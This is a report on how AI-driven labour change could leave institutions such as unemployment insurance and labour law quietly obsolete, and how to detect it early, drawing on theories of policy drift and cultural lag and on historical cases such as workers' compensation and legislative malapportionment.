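# Detecting slow institutional obsolescence caused by AI before it becomes irreversible

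## What it means for an institution to go out of date

An institution is a lasting set of rules, organisations and shared expectations that governs behaviour, such as unemployment insurance or collective bargaining. An institution is obsolete when it still operates but no longer does its job, because a condition it relied on has gone. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make institutions obsolete without anyone repealing a law. For example, suppose a computer science graduate in the United States applies for junior programming jobs and gets none, because firms now use AI for the work they used to give to beginners. The graduate wants a wage and has none, but unemployment insurance is meant for people who have lost a job, and the graduate has not lost one.

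According to the US Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, a claimant must have earned enough, or worked long enough, during a "base period", which in most states is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. A graduate who spent those quarters studying will usually not qualify. The weekly claims figures also leave out new entrants to the labor force who have not yet earned benefit rights, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*.

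The government's monthly household survey does better, up to a point. It counts as unemployed anyone who has no job, is available for work and has actively looked for it in the past four weeks, whatever their work history. But *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, points out that the survey lists unemployed people under their most recent occupation. (AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, not of how many jobs have been lost.) A graduate who is looking for programming work but last worked as a waiter is therefore listed as an unemployed waiter. If the graduate gives up and takes a job in a shop, the survey counts them as employed. That seems to happen often. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reports on a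 Census Bureau paper about graduates of the most exposed subjects. About half of their loss in earnings came from a shift into other industries, mainly low-paying ones such as restaurants and retail.

The gap in the rules predates AI. The National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers, had already spent a decade pressing for a benefit to fill it, according to its *Why Today's Graduates Need a Jobseekers' Allowance*. The proposal would pay up to $250 a week, for six months at most, to new entrants and others whom the regular insurance leaves out. AI may change how many people fall into the gap and how long they stay there. Leaving out new graduates did little harm while most of them found a first job quickly, but it does much more if long waits become common. There are signs that they might. A report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the American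 shortfall of white-collar jobs at 1.5 million and traces it to people whom firms never hired, though the report's researchers doubt that AI explains all of it.

### Obsolete rules and drifting policies

Lawyers have a narrower notion of obsolescence. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) defines a legal rule as obsolete when its justification rests on a premise that no longer exists. New technology can cause this by replacing the conduct that the rule governs. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant tapes. Copying later moved to the internet, and although the Act is still in force, owners received nothing under it for most of that copying. Technology can also remove the facts that justified a rule. A Californian statute of 1872 presumed a husband to be the father of his wife's child unless he was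 impotent, which made sense only while nobody could test paternity. Finally, technology can make a rule too expensive to enforce, as radar detectors do for speed limits. *Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001) gives much the same list and adds that a change in the facts can leave legal categories "obsolete, even meaningless".

Bennett Moses deliberately considers only technologies that call for new law simply by existing. She sets aside cases in which a technology changes the economy and the changed economy then unsettles the law. Most of what AI might do to welfare systems and labour law falls into this second group. A chatbot, for example, would create a need to amend unemployment law only if firms adopted it, hired fewer beginners as a result, and continued to do so until a large group had no way into insured work. Each of those steps takes time and has other possible causes,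 so this kind of obsolescence is much harder to detect than an outdated rule about tapes.

Political scientists use the term "policy drift" for a change in what a policy achieves that comes from not updating its rules when circumstances change. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) reserves the term for cases in which the formal rules stay the same, and describes the process as gradual and relatively hidden. Drift can lead to obsolescence, but a policy can drift without becoming obsolete. A minimum wage that is not indexed to inflation drifts every year that prices rise, but a legislature can fix that by raising one number. Drift can even make a policy do more than its founders intended, and Galvin and Hacker class American disability insurance as an example of this expansionary drift. A policy is obsolete only when the condition it depended on has gone, so that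 updating its figures would no longer restore its purpose.

A management paper, *When Institutions Cannot Keep up with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes close to this idea with its term "assumption decay", the slow erosion of the beliefs by which an institution makes sense of its own work. One of its examples is a personnel department that still signs off on hiring decisions but can no longer explain or challenge the algorithm that makes them. The paper is purely conceptual. It recommends interviews and audits of decisions to track the decay, and the index it suggests for measuring it was still only a proposal. It is also about what institutions understand, whereas the unemployment case depends on the more material question of who has a wage.

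Early detection requires leading indicators, which change before a failure, rather than lagging indicators, which change afterwards. In Gioino's account, hiring of young workers in exposed industries began to fall within months of the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in late 2022, but students did not begin to leave computer science in visible numbers until about three years later. Anyone who relied on enrolment figures would have learned of the change after several classes had graduated into it. Insurance claims might not change at all, since the people in trouble cannot claim.

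Timing matters most where a failure is irreversible, meaning that it is impossible to undo later or far harder to undo then than to address now. Galvin and Hacker give some reason to expect that reform gets harder with delay. While an outdated policy stays in force, the people it fails build workarounds, which create new problems and interest groups that later reformers have to deal with. But their cases do not show that drift makes reform permanently impossible. Of the four American policies they study, health care and welfare ended in major legislation, while labour law and disability insurance did not.

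### The assumptions at stake

Welfare systems and labour law rely mainly on four mechanisms. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own part of their former wage for a limited time, at most 26 weeks in most American states. A payroll tax takes a percentage of the wages employers pay, and in most states a payroll tax on employers is the only source of funding for unemployment benefits. Employee status is a legal classification that gives a worker protections such as a minimum wage and requires the employer to provide them; independent contractors mostly lack these protections. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates pay and conditions for a group of workers, whose leverage comes largely from their ability to stop work together.

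Democratic procedures have depended on governments needing their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to listen. These procedures have also depended on the time it takes to write to an official or collect signatures, because that effort lets officials get some idea of how many people care from the volume of letters and petitions.

| Area | Assumption | Observation that would show it failing |
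|---|---|---|
| Welfare systems | Income comes through jobs | National income grows while fewer adults have earnings and the labour share (the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits) keeps falling |
| Welfare systems | Wages finance benefits | Payroll tax receipts shrink relative to the economy although tax rates stay the same |
| Welfare systems | People in need have a work record | The recipiency rate (the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment benefit) falls under unchanged rules, because more of the unemployed lack the required earnings |
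| Labour law | Each job has an identifiable employer and employee | Courts more often struggle to say who employs a worker, and a growing share of workers has no employer in law |
| Labour law | Employers need workers' labour | Strikes interrupt less output, and unions of the same size win less |
| Democratic procedures | States depend on citizens | Governments draw less of their revenue from people's earnings and need fewer people to staff offices and armed forces |
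| Democratic procedures | Taking part costs effort | Comments, petitions and letters multiply while the number of people behind them does not |

Most of these observations pair a change in the world with something that did not change, such as a tax rate or the size of a union. They mean little without that second half, and they can mislead even with it. The recipiency rate, for example, can be low for reasons that have nothing to do with work records. The think tank Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75 percent of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits never applied. Confusing rules and a complicated application process put many of them off. A simpler form would help those people but not the graduate.

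### Repeal, underfunding and recession

Legislators can weaken an institution on purpose, and to an unemployed person the result may feel the same as if the institution had gone out of date. North Carolina cut both the amount and the duration of its unemployment benefits in 2013, and Equitable Growth reports that workers there afterward found jobs that suited them less well and paid less. A deliberate cut can be traced to a dated vote and a written law, but obsolescence can't, so it makes sense to check first whether the rules changed.

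Underfunding is harder to separate from obsolescence. After the recession of 2007–2009, many states lowered the share of wages that their unemployment insurance replaced, because their funds had run down. Galvin and Hacker count it as drift when a regulator's inspectors become too few for the number of workplaces. One test is to imagine the institution fully funded under its present rules. An inspectorate with enough inspectors would work again, but a fully funded unemployment office would still turn the graduate away. This test fails in one important case. If a benefit fund runs dry because fewer people earn the wages that feed it, the shortage is itself a result of the fund's failed assumption, and a grant from general taxation would hide the problem for a while.

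An ordinary recession also leaves graduates without work, but it passes. Equitable Growth describes unemployment insurance as a system for such cyclical shocks, unsuited to a restructuring of the labour market. The two should look different in employment data, because a recession usually brings layoffs, while the graduate's problem is that nobody is hiring. Atkinson and Yamco looked for this difference in the household survey and found no increase in young workers moving from highly exposed occupations into unemployment. But young people entering the labour force had become less likely to find work in those occupations straight away, a pattern that did not resemble past business cycles. They add that the cause might be something else correlated with exposure, such as education.

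The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that hiring had slowed both in industries exposed to AI and elsewhere. A Census Bureau working paper, *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), estimates that monetary policy shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025, though it finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hires. A slump and a structural change can therefore happen at the same time and affect the same statistics, so attributing the decline to only one of them would probably be wrong.

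AI might also damage institutions directly. *How AI Destroys Institutions* argues that the way AI systems function erodes the transparency, cooperation and accountability on which civic institutions depend. If that is right, an institution could fail while every assumption in the table still held. The remedy would then be to change how people use AI inside the institution, because updating its rules to fit a changed economy would not address the cause.

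### How to judge the evidence

By late 2026 AI could do much of the routine work that firms give to junior office staff. For this reason, a report described by Irwin and Brown warned that young people may lose the jobs in which they gain experience. Workers and firms had adopted AI widely but often used it lightly. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a PwC survey from August in which 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which 14% of respondents said that AI had shrunk their workforce, while two-thirds reported little or no change in total employment.

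It is easy to read too much into figures like these. In June 2026, economists, civil servants and campaigners met in Brussels to rank the signals that the European Union should follow. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports that the highest-ranked were junior vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and the labour share. The participants also complained that people often treat exposure as if it measured the risk of losing a job, and warned that even the best indicators differ greatly in reliability and in how firmly they tie a change to AI.

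The evidence on institutional obsolescence comes from theories of institutional change, historical cases, studies of jobs and AI use, benefit and tax records, legal and workplace records, measures of democracy, and proposals for warning thresholds. For each kind, we can ask whether it shows that an institution's rules depend on conditions that no longer hold, whether it shows that AI is the cause, and whether it shows this early enough for repair to still be practical.

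## Theory: why an institution can decay without anyone noticing

Most theories of institutional change are older than modern AI. They matter for detection because each gives a reason why rules stay the same while their surroundings change, which suggests where to look for early signs of decay.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of the institutions around it "cultural lag". In his theory, such delays cause most of what people call social problems, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*. *Social Change*, an analysis of the theory, gives the example of families that moved from farming to industrial work. The problems this caused lasted until governments introduced compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws.

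Ogburn listed several causes of delay. Sometimes nobody has yet invented an institution suited to the new conditions. Sometimes lawmaking is slow, as in his day, when most American state legislatures met only every two years. Often only a small group needs a change, but the whole society has to agree to it and wealthier people have to pay for it. The jobless graduate described earlier is in that position, since a benefit for new entrants would help few voters and cost many.

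Critics usually object that judging a lag is subjective, and Ogburn saw the difficulty himself. One of his examples was the Hopi of Arizona, who lived on top of steep mesas, probably for defence. They kept carrying water up several hundred feet for about fifty years after the danger of attack had passed. An outsider may call that a lag, but the Hopi may have valued the site for other reasons. Ogburn admitted that it is hard to prove that an institution fitted its conditions at one date and not at another. He also saw that any new proposal for reform makes the existing arrangement look outdated, whether or not the proposal is good. His evidence for a lag in compensation for injured workers was stronger, because statutes can be dated.

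An observer can reduce the problem by choosing a measure in advance from the institution's founding law. For unemployment insurance, it might be the share of lost wages that the benefit replaces. People would still disagree about what the founders intended, but they would be using the same measure.

### Drift, conversion and layering

Hacker (2004) argued in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that institutions often lag because people work to delay change, although the word "lag" suggests that they are merely slow.

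Hacker found that American social programmes were covering a shrinking share of the risks people faced, although most of the programmes had survived and legislators had seldom voted to cut them. The programmes were built around a male breadwinner, but since the 1970s earnings had become less steady, job losses were more often permanent, and more families had either a single parent or two working ones. This is policy drift, and Hacker thought it the most widespread kind of change in American social policy in the 1980s and 1990s. Other researchers had concluded that the welfare state was stable because they looked for cuts to programmes and found few large ones.

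A policy's effects can also change through conversion or layering. In conversion, the people who run a policy use it for new purposes without changing its formal rules. American tax law, for example, subsidises workplace pensions and health plans but lets employers decide what to offer and to whom, so employers could cut back the benefits while the law stayed the same. In layering, legislators keep the old policy and add a new one beside it, such as tax breaks for private retirement accounts that compete with public pensions. According to Hacker, the likely form of change depends on how hard it is to pass a new law and to repurpose the existing policy from within.

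| | Policy is hard to bend from within | Policy is easy to bend from within |
|---|---|---|
| New laws are hard to pass | Drift: public programmes cover fewer of the risks people face | Conversion: employers restructure subsidised workplace benefits |
| New laws are easier to pass | Layering: tax breaks for private retirement accounts | Open revision: the 1996 welfare reform |

Hacker's clearest case of deliberate drift began in 1974, when Congress passed a law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. At the time, most plans belonged to insurers, who pooled the medical risks of many firms. Employers then moved to self-financed plans, partly to escape regulation, and the clause came to block states' efforts to cover the growing number of uninsured people. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop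 Congress from amending the law, which was fairly easy.

Drift is most likely under four conditions, all of which an observer can check before anything has gone wrong. The political system has many veto points, or bodies that can each stop a law, such as two chambers and a president. The parties that control those bodies are polarised. The policy has no mechanism that updates it automatically, such as an index that raises a benefit with prices. Finally, some organised group gains from inaction. Galvin and Hacker add that such a group will often prefer blocking bills to repealing the policy openly, because the public can seldom tell who blocked a bill. Voters rarely start an update by themselves, because somebody first has to convince them that a law that never passed would have made them better off.

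These conditions are a useful but limited guide to where drift could happen. A deadlocked legislature does no harm to a rule if the circumstances around it don't change. Automatic updating protects only against changes that somebody foresaw. For example, indexing can keep a benefit in line with prices, but it cannot extend the benefit to a kind of claimant the drafters left out.

Hacker's argument also affects what records to keep. Protection can shrink because legislators change the rules, because officials apply them differently, or because the risks change, and only the first appears in the statute book. A researcher who looks only at laws passed would miss even the defeat of health insurance reform in the early 1990s, which had large consequences. A list of failed attempts to update an institution, and who opposed them, would therefore provide evidence that most monitoring misses.

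### Telling the processes apart as they happen

Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that scholars had no clear empirical signs to tell drift, conversion and layering apart. They set out observable indicators for several processes of gradual change and checked them against existing research on political economy.

Some signs are visible while a change is under way. One is the clarity of the rules, since Hacker expects conversion to be easier where they are unclear. The base-period requirement in unemployment insurance is precise and leaves officials little room to stretch it to new graduates, so conversion is unlikely and drift more likely. Researchers can also measure the resources of the groups that want a change, such as lobbying budgets or seats in a legislature. Under drift, though, it is harder to know whose resources to count, because the groups that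 benefit may not need to do anything.

The effect of incentives is harder to judge at the time. If a law makes contractors cheaper than employees, firms have an obvious motive to reclassify their staff, but nobody can be sure how many will do so until they have. An observer can say which process is likely but can confirm it only in hindsight. Rocco and Thurston's check against existing research has a similar weakness. Agreement with finished studies suggests that the indicators can sort known cases, but it doesn't show how many false alarms they would have raised along the way.

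Some researchers have tried to detect institutional change while its outcome is still undecided. In *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier based on a language model to find signs of uncertainty about institutions in newspaper articles. They ran it on 11.95 million articles published in the *Times* of London between 1800 and 2019. The resulting index is high in some periods that ended without formal change. Histories that work backwards from a reform tend to leave such periods out. The index also gave earlier signals of the First World War than established indices of geopolitical and economic risk. In *Spotting Social Change In Real Time*, Gaskell describes a simpler proposal to ask people regularly what they expect of their institutions, for example whether elections will still decide who holds power in five years.

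Both methods depend on somebody having noticed that an institution is in doubt. That assumption is reasonable before a war or a coup, but much less safe for a slow change in who qualifies for a benefit, which could continue for years without prompting a worried article or survey answer.

### Self-enforcing institutions

Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, explain why people might fail to notice an institution decaying. In game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when their results depend on one another's choices, an institution is self-enforcing when each party has reason to keep to it as long as the others do. Nobody inside such an institution has a motive to behave differently, so change seems to require a shock from outside. Greif and Laitin start from the puzzle that some institutions nevertheless gradually undermine themselves.

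Models normally treat the conditions that make cooperation worthwhile, such as the parties' wealth, strength and loyalties, as fixed. Greif and Laitin point out that some of these are quasi-parameters, which look fixed in the short run but which the institution itself slowly changes. Because an institution can survive over a range of conditions, a small change in a quasi-parameter leaves behaviour the same but alters how much more change the institution can survive. An institution reinforces itself if it widens that range over time, and undermines itself if it narrows it.

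Greif and Laitin give three reasons why behaviour persists after conditions have begun to change. The first is that people cannot observe everything that matters to a decision, such as how patient others are or what alternatives they have, so they rely on shared rules to predict what others will do. As long as everyone behaves as before, the rules seem to hold, and each person takes the others' behaviour as evidence that nothing has changed.

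The second reason is that attention is scarce. Rules let people act without working out the best choice each time, so they may miss a change they could have seen. Those who do see it may have no incentive to tell anyone. Finally, even people who know that an arrangement no longer suits them must coordinate on a replacement, and they may disagree about how to divide the gains or wait for someone else to do the organising.

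Slow change can therefore look sudden. Pressure builds while behaviour stays the same, until a crisis reveals that the old behaviour no longer benefits the people who follow it. Greif and Laitin mention a French case from the work of the political scientist Jonah Levy. As the French state took more control of the economy, it bypassed local business associations and gradually weakened them. The loss mattered only in the 1980s, when a left-wing government wanted to revive local economies from below and found no organised businesses to work with.

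### Venice and Genoa

The paper's main historical evidence is a comparison of two Italian trading cities. Both depended on powerful clans that cooperated in overseas commerce, and both had elected leaders subject to law.

From 1096, the clans of Genoa kept the peace by deterrence. Each refrained from seizing the city because the others were strong enough to resist. Cooperation made Genoa richer, which also made it more tempting to seize. The clans prepared for conflict by fortifying their neighbourhoods, building networks of clients and teaching their members to avenge insults. From 1154, the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened northern Italy, which gave the clans a reason to hold together, and trade grew further. In 1164, civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away. The outside threat was now as low as it had been before 1154, when Genoa was peaceful, but this time the city fell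 into a long civil war.

This is the most persuasive part of the comparison, because similar outside conditions had opposite results. Greif and Laitin attribute the difference to changes inside the city, in its wealth and in the clans' preparations for war. In 1194 the Genoese brought in a *podestà*, a hired outsider who governed for a year with his own soldiers and received his pay at the end. His troops could tip the balance against any clan that attacked. The system worked for a time, but the clans kept arming, and it too collapsed.

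Venice had its own period of clan warfare. Its later institutions relied on the expectation that the clans would unite against any one that tried to take over, and they gave every important clan a share of offices and profits. From 1032 councils limited the power of the Doge, the city's elected head. To choose a new Doge, the Venetians drew thirty men by lot from the Great Council and then went through nine more rounds of lots and delegation, with no more than one member of a family on any committee. Clans gained little from private soldiers under this system. Clan loyalties faded, and the system became harder to overthrow.

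Anyone who monitored Genoa in 1160 by counting street battles would have concluded that the city was healthy. Counting fortified houses would have been more informative, but this is easier to see in hindsight. Greif and Laitin knew what later happened in Genoa and Venice, and they had no continuous measurements of clan loyalty or strength. They also note that Venice probably began with less inequality between its clans and had a run of able leaders, so its institutions may not be the only reason it fared better.

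An institution can also be self-enforcing without doing its job, which makes the theory harder to apply to obsolescence. Greif and Laitin give the example of social security. Public pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children who will support them in old age. Over time there are more pensioners for each worker, so each person can expect a worse return. Political support nevertheless grows, because more voters are old. A pension system can therefore become less able to keep its promises and harder to reform at the same time, and neither its popularity nor people's compliance would show that anything was wrong.

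### A worked example: the shrinking margin

A small model with invented numbers shows how an institution can weaken without any change in behaviour. Suppose an employer and its workers renew a bargain every year. The employer gets a payoff R of 3 each year it keeps the bargain. If it breaks the bargain, it gets a one-off payoff T of 5, but the workers never cooperate again and it gets a lower payoff P in every later year. Let d be the employer's patience, the value it puts today on one unit of payoff a year from now.

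Keeping the bargain for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth T + dP/(1 − d). The first is at least as large as the second when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical value, the least patience at which the bargain holds. Suppose the employer's patience is 0.7 and automation makes workers less necessary. A breakdown then hurts the employer less, so P rises.

| P, payoff after a breakdown | Critical patience | Margin (0.7 minus critical patience) | Value of keeping the bargain | Value of breaking it | Employer's choice |
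|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 7.3 | Keeps it |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 10.0 | 8.5 | Keeps it |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 10.0 | 9.7 | Keeps it |
| 2.2 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 10.0 | 10.1 | Breaks it |

The bargain fails when P passes about 2.14. Until then the employer behaves exactly the same way each year, so a record of strikes, breaches or wage settlements would contain no warning. The margin shrinks from the beginning, so measuring it would give an earlier warning than watching behaviour.

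An observer's prediction of when the bargain will fail depends on how they measure the margin. The critical patience rises faster as P rises, so someone who extended the trend from its starting slope would wrongly expect the bargain to last until P reached 2.6. The gap between the value of keeping the bargain and the value of breaking it shrinks in a straight line, so extending that trend would give the right answer.

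Automation does not have to end the bargain. If it makes the firm more productive and raises the employer's payoff from cooperation to 3.5, the critical patience at P = 2 falls back to its original value of 0.50.

Nobody can observe P directly while the bargain lasts, because it is the payoff from something that has not happened. An observer would have to estimate it from related evidence, such as how much a similar firm can produce during a strike. The model also assumes that the employer knows P. If Greif and Laitin are right about knowledge and attention, real employers may keep to a bargain for some time after it has stopped benefiting them, until one of them experiments and the others copy it. The margin would then be negative while everything still looked normal, and the bargain might end very quickly.

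### Automation as a shock and as a quasi-parameter

In the example, P rises because of an outside shock, as it would if a technology company developed better software. Automation becomes a quasi-parameter to the extent that the institution itself speeds it up, plausibly through payroll taxes. Suppose a worker earns $50,000, a payroll tax adds 10 percent, and software could do the same work for $52,000. The firm would keep the worker if there were no tax, but the tax raises the worker's cost to $55,000, so the firm buys the software. The benefit fund then loses a contributor. If the government raises the tax rate to make up the loss, it gives other firms a reason to replace workers with software.

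This argument is an analogy with Greif and Laitin's pension example, and its strength depends on who ends up paying the tax. If employers pass it on through lower wages, labour costs them no more than it would without the tax, and the loop largely disappears. The loop would also matter little if the software cost $5,000, because the firm would then replace the worker under any tax system.

The distinction affects the remedy. A government can slow a self-undermining process by changing the institution, such as by moving part of the tax from wages to profits or consumption. If automation comes from outside, the same reform might protect the fund's revenue but would do little to slow the technology. Internal and external causes can also combine. Genoa had once managed without an outside threat, but years of internal change left the city unable to withstand losing one. Similarly, a recession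 that an insurance fund would have survived in 2019 might exhaust it once its base of taxed wages has shrunk.

### Whether people notice gradual change

Attention is the easiest of Greif and Laitin's reasons for persistence to test in a laboratory, and the closest experiments concern climate. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond differently to a gradual trend and to a yes/no record of the same trend. According to the researchers' own account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, participants saw a graph showing either a fictional town's winter temperatures or whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers had generated the data so that the two trends were equally strong.

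People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw temperatures did. Across experiments with 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings follow a normal curve, the average viewer of the lake record rated the effect higher than about two-thirds of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The result held when the researchers used real records.

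Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested a reason. Participants who saw yes/no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on when it had happened. Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual.

The experiments support one part of the attention argument, which is that a steady trend makes a weaker impression than an equally strong trend that people see as a series of events. But the experiments made change easy to notice, because participants had decades of data in front of them and a researcher asking about change. People who live through a slow change have neither, and may come to regard each new year as normal. The experiments also did not measure whether anyone acted differently, which is what matters for an institution.

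Given this finding, a yes/no indicator, such as whether a state's benefit fund had to borrow this year, would probably catch more attention than a small fall in the fund's average balance. But it would also encourage people to date the trouble to the first year of borrowing, even though the decline began long before. A sensible monitor would publish the yes/no record for the public and keep the continuous one for estimating how much time is left.

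### Expiration Theory and the AI Pressure Clock

*When Institutions Cannot Keep up with Artificial Intelligence*, a recent paper, introduces the term "assumption decay" and builds on it to propose an "Expiration Theory". The theory holds that an institution nears expiry when its founding beliefs no longer hold, its structure is too slow and rigid for an environment shaped by AI, the public begins to doubt it, and it cannot interpret what AI is changing.

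The paper's diagnostic tool, the "AI Pressure Clock", places institutions on a grid by how much AI disrupts them and how well they can adapt. Slow, precedent-based legal systems and electoral oversight fall into the quadrant with high disruption and low resilience, where the paper calls for radical redesign. Health care also faces high disruption but adapts well. Universities with rigid curricula look stable for now but would be vulnerable if AI use rose quickly, and live performing arts face little threat. The paper recommends repeating the assessment over time because institutions can move between quadrants.

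Nobody seems to have tested the theory or the grid, which draws on existing literature and examples rather than interviews, surveys or observation. The paper gives no rule for scoring an institution on either dimension, so two people could place the same court in different quarters of the grid. Cultural lag has long drawn the same complaint. The paper also does not specify how far its proposed index of assumption decay would have to fall before an institution changed category.

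The paper's criteria are not equally useful as early warnings. The paper argues that an institution can expire before it visibly loses legitimacy, so by that reasoning public doubt would be a lagging indicator. It also describes drift as a subtle shift in interpretation, which is closer to what Hacker calls conversion. Someone using that description would look for officials reading the rules in new ways and could miss drift in a policy whose rules and interpretation had both stayed the same.

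The most useful criterion is the one about founding beliefs, provided the user replaces a broad belief such as "human judgment is essential" with something measurable, such as the share of job seekers who have enough past earnings to claim benefits. Testing the grid itself would take years. Researchers would have to score a set of institutions now, under written rules, and later check whether those they had marked as fragile had done worse than the rest.

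## Historical cases: how long past mismatches went unrepaired

In most of the well-documented cases, somebody noticed that a rule no longer fit, often decades before anything changed. Theories of institutional change give several reasons why people may fail to notice, so the delays include both the time people took to see a mismatch and the time they took to repair it. Better indicators would directly shorten only the time it takes to see a mismatch.

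### Accidents at work in the United States

Before 1911, most injured American workers could get compensation only by showing that their employer had been negligent. The rule dated from a time of farms and hand tools, when accidents were few. Judges made it harsher just as machinery was spreading, by accepting new defences for employers from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States. An employer owed nothing if the worker had known of the danger when taking the job, if the worker's carelessness had contributed to the accident, or if a fellow worker had caused it.

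Ogburn used workers' compensation in *Social Change* to measure a cultural lag in years. He had to decide when accidents had become common enough to call for a different system, but nobody had counted them, so he estimated the number from later death rates. The 1870 census recorded about 3.5 million men in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. In 1913, about one man in a thousand in such work died in an accident. At that rate, 3,500 men would have died in 1870, and another 100,000 or so would have been disabled for at least four weeks. Ogburn thought that even half as many would have justified a new law. Since railways, coal output and towns had all grown quickly from 1850, he dated the start of the mismatch to between 1850 and 1870. He dated its end to about 1915, when most of the industrial states had compensation laws, which gave a lag of about half a century.

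The end date of the lag is much firmer than the start date. Ogburn had to assume that workplaces in 1870 were roughly as deadly as those in 1913, and his own range of starting dates implies a lag of 45 to 65 years. Germany's compensation system, in place in 1884, is a better benchmark because it gave American legislators a working model to copy for 27 years before the first lasting state laws.

Good evidence about how the old rules worked came late. One New York study of 902 accidents found that 44 percent of the victims had received nothing, not even their medical expenses. In Illinois, only 53 percent of the injured workers who were compensated received the money within two years. The economic historian Price Fishback reports that about half the families in samples of fatal accidents received some payment, typically around a year's income. Many of these figures come from commissions that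 states set up when already considering reform, so they could hardly have served as an early warning.

States had meanwhile tried to patch the negligence rules. Seven, beginning with Alabama in 1885, passed laws that weakened the fellow-worker defence, and about twenty changed it for railways. Injured workers still had to sue, and legal costs took between 10 and 50 percent of what they won.

Then the law changed quickly. Nine states passed compensation laws in 1911, and 42 of the 48 had lasting ones by the end of 1920. These laws paid injured workers up to about two-thirds of their wages, whoever was at fault. Fishback credits social reformers less than employers, who had come to want the change. Some employers feared unpredictable juries, and others feared that legislatures would take away more of their defences. Employers could also recover much of the cost, because the wages of non-union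 workers fell after the laws came in. Insurance companies expected more business if states did not set up their own insurance funds. Workers gained too, even those whose wages fell, because they had found it hard to buy accident insurance for themselves.

These groups still fought over benefit levels and state insurance funds, in some places for years. Courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Missouri's voters rejected compensation three times before accepting it in 1926, and Mississippi did not adopt it until 1948. If Fishback is right, accident counts would have shown that the old system was failing workers but would have been little help in predicting when it would end. The size of jury awards might have been a better predictor, since those awards gave employers a reason to change sides.

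### Seats that no longer matched the population

Unequal representation is much easier to measure than workplace danger, because it takes only a head count and a list of seats. By 1832 most English boroughs had held their two seats in the House of Commons for centuries, and many had been places of some importance when they acquired them. Old Sarum, a hill near Salisbury, had lost its inhabitants in the Middle Ages. In 1831 it had eleven voters, none of whom lived there, but it still elected two members. Manchester had more than 140,000 people and no member of its own. Cornwall had one member for about every 7,000 people and Lancashire one for about every 95,000, a ratio of more than 13 to 1.

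People had noticed the mismatch long before it was repaired. In the 1650s, Oliver Cromwell's government gave Manchester and Leeds a seat each, but Parliament soon went back to the old list of constituencies. The philosopher John Locke complained about Old Sarum in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). In 1785 the prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, proposed to abolish 36 small boroughs and pay their patrons for the loss. The Commons voted him down by 248 to 174.

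Reform needed the consent of the people who stood to lose by it. Landowners who controlled small boroughs could choose their MPs, and many of these landowners sat in the House of Lords. The Lords rejected a reform bill in October 1831, and riots broke out in Nottingham, Derby and Bristol. The Lords gave way the next year, after more unrest and after the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished 56 boroughs and gave seats to Manchester, Birmingham and other large towns, 143 years after Locke's complaint.

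Unlike the British system, Tennessee's constitution required the legislature to reallocate its seats every ten years according to the number of qualified voters. The legislature did this in 1901, but every later bill to redraw the districts failed. By the time the US Supreme Court heard *Baker v. Carr*, Moore County, with 2,340 voters, had the same representation as Rutherford County, with 25,316. About 37 percent of the state's voters could elect 20 of its 33 senators.

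Legislators from the small counties had no reason to vote away their own seats, and Tennessee's voters could not propose laws by petition. The state's supreme court refused to intervene in 1956, reasoning that striking down the 1901 law would leave no lawful legislature to pass a new one. The US Supreme Court had also kept out of such disputes, but in 1962 it ruled in *Baker v. Carr* that federal courts could hear them. Two years later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, it required state legislative districts to have roughly equal populations.

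In this case, the federal census had published evidence of the mismatch every ten years, and the constitution specified the remedy. Repair still took 51 years from the first missed deadline in 1911, because nobody outside the legislature would enforce the rule until 1962.

### Four American policies that drifted

In both cases, the people who gained from the old arrangement could block its repair. Galvin and Hacker studied what happens to politics while such a blockage lasts. They looked at four American policies that had drifted a long way, chosen to differ in whether their reach had shrunk or grown and whether Congress had eventually passed a major reform.

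| | Major reform | No major reform |
|---|---|---|
| Reach shrank | Health care (2010) | Labour law |
| Reach grew | Welfare (1996) | Disability insurance |

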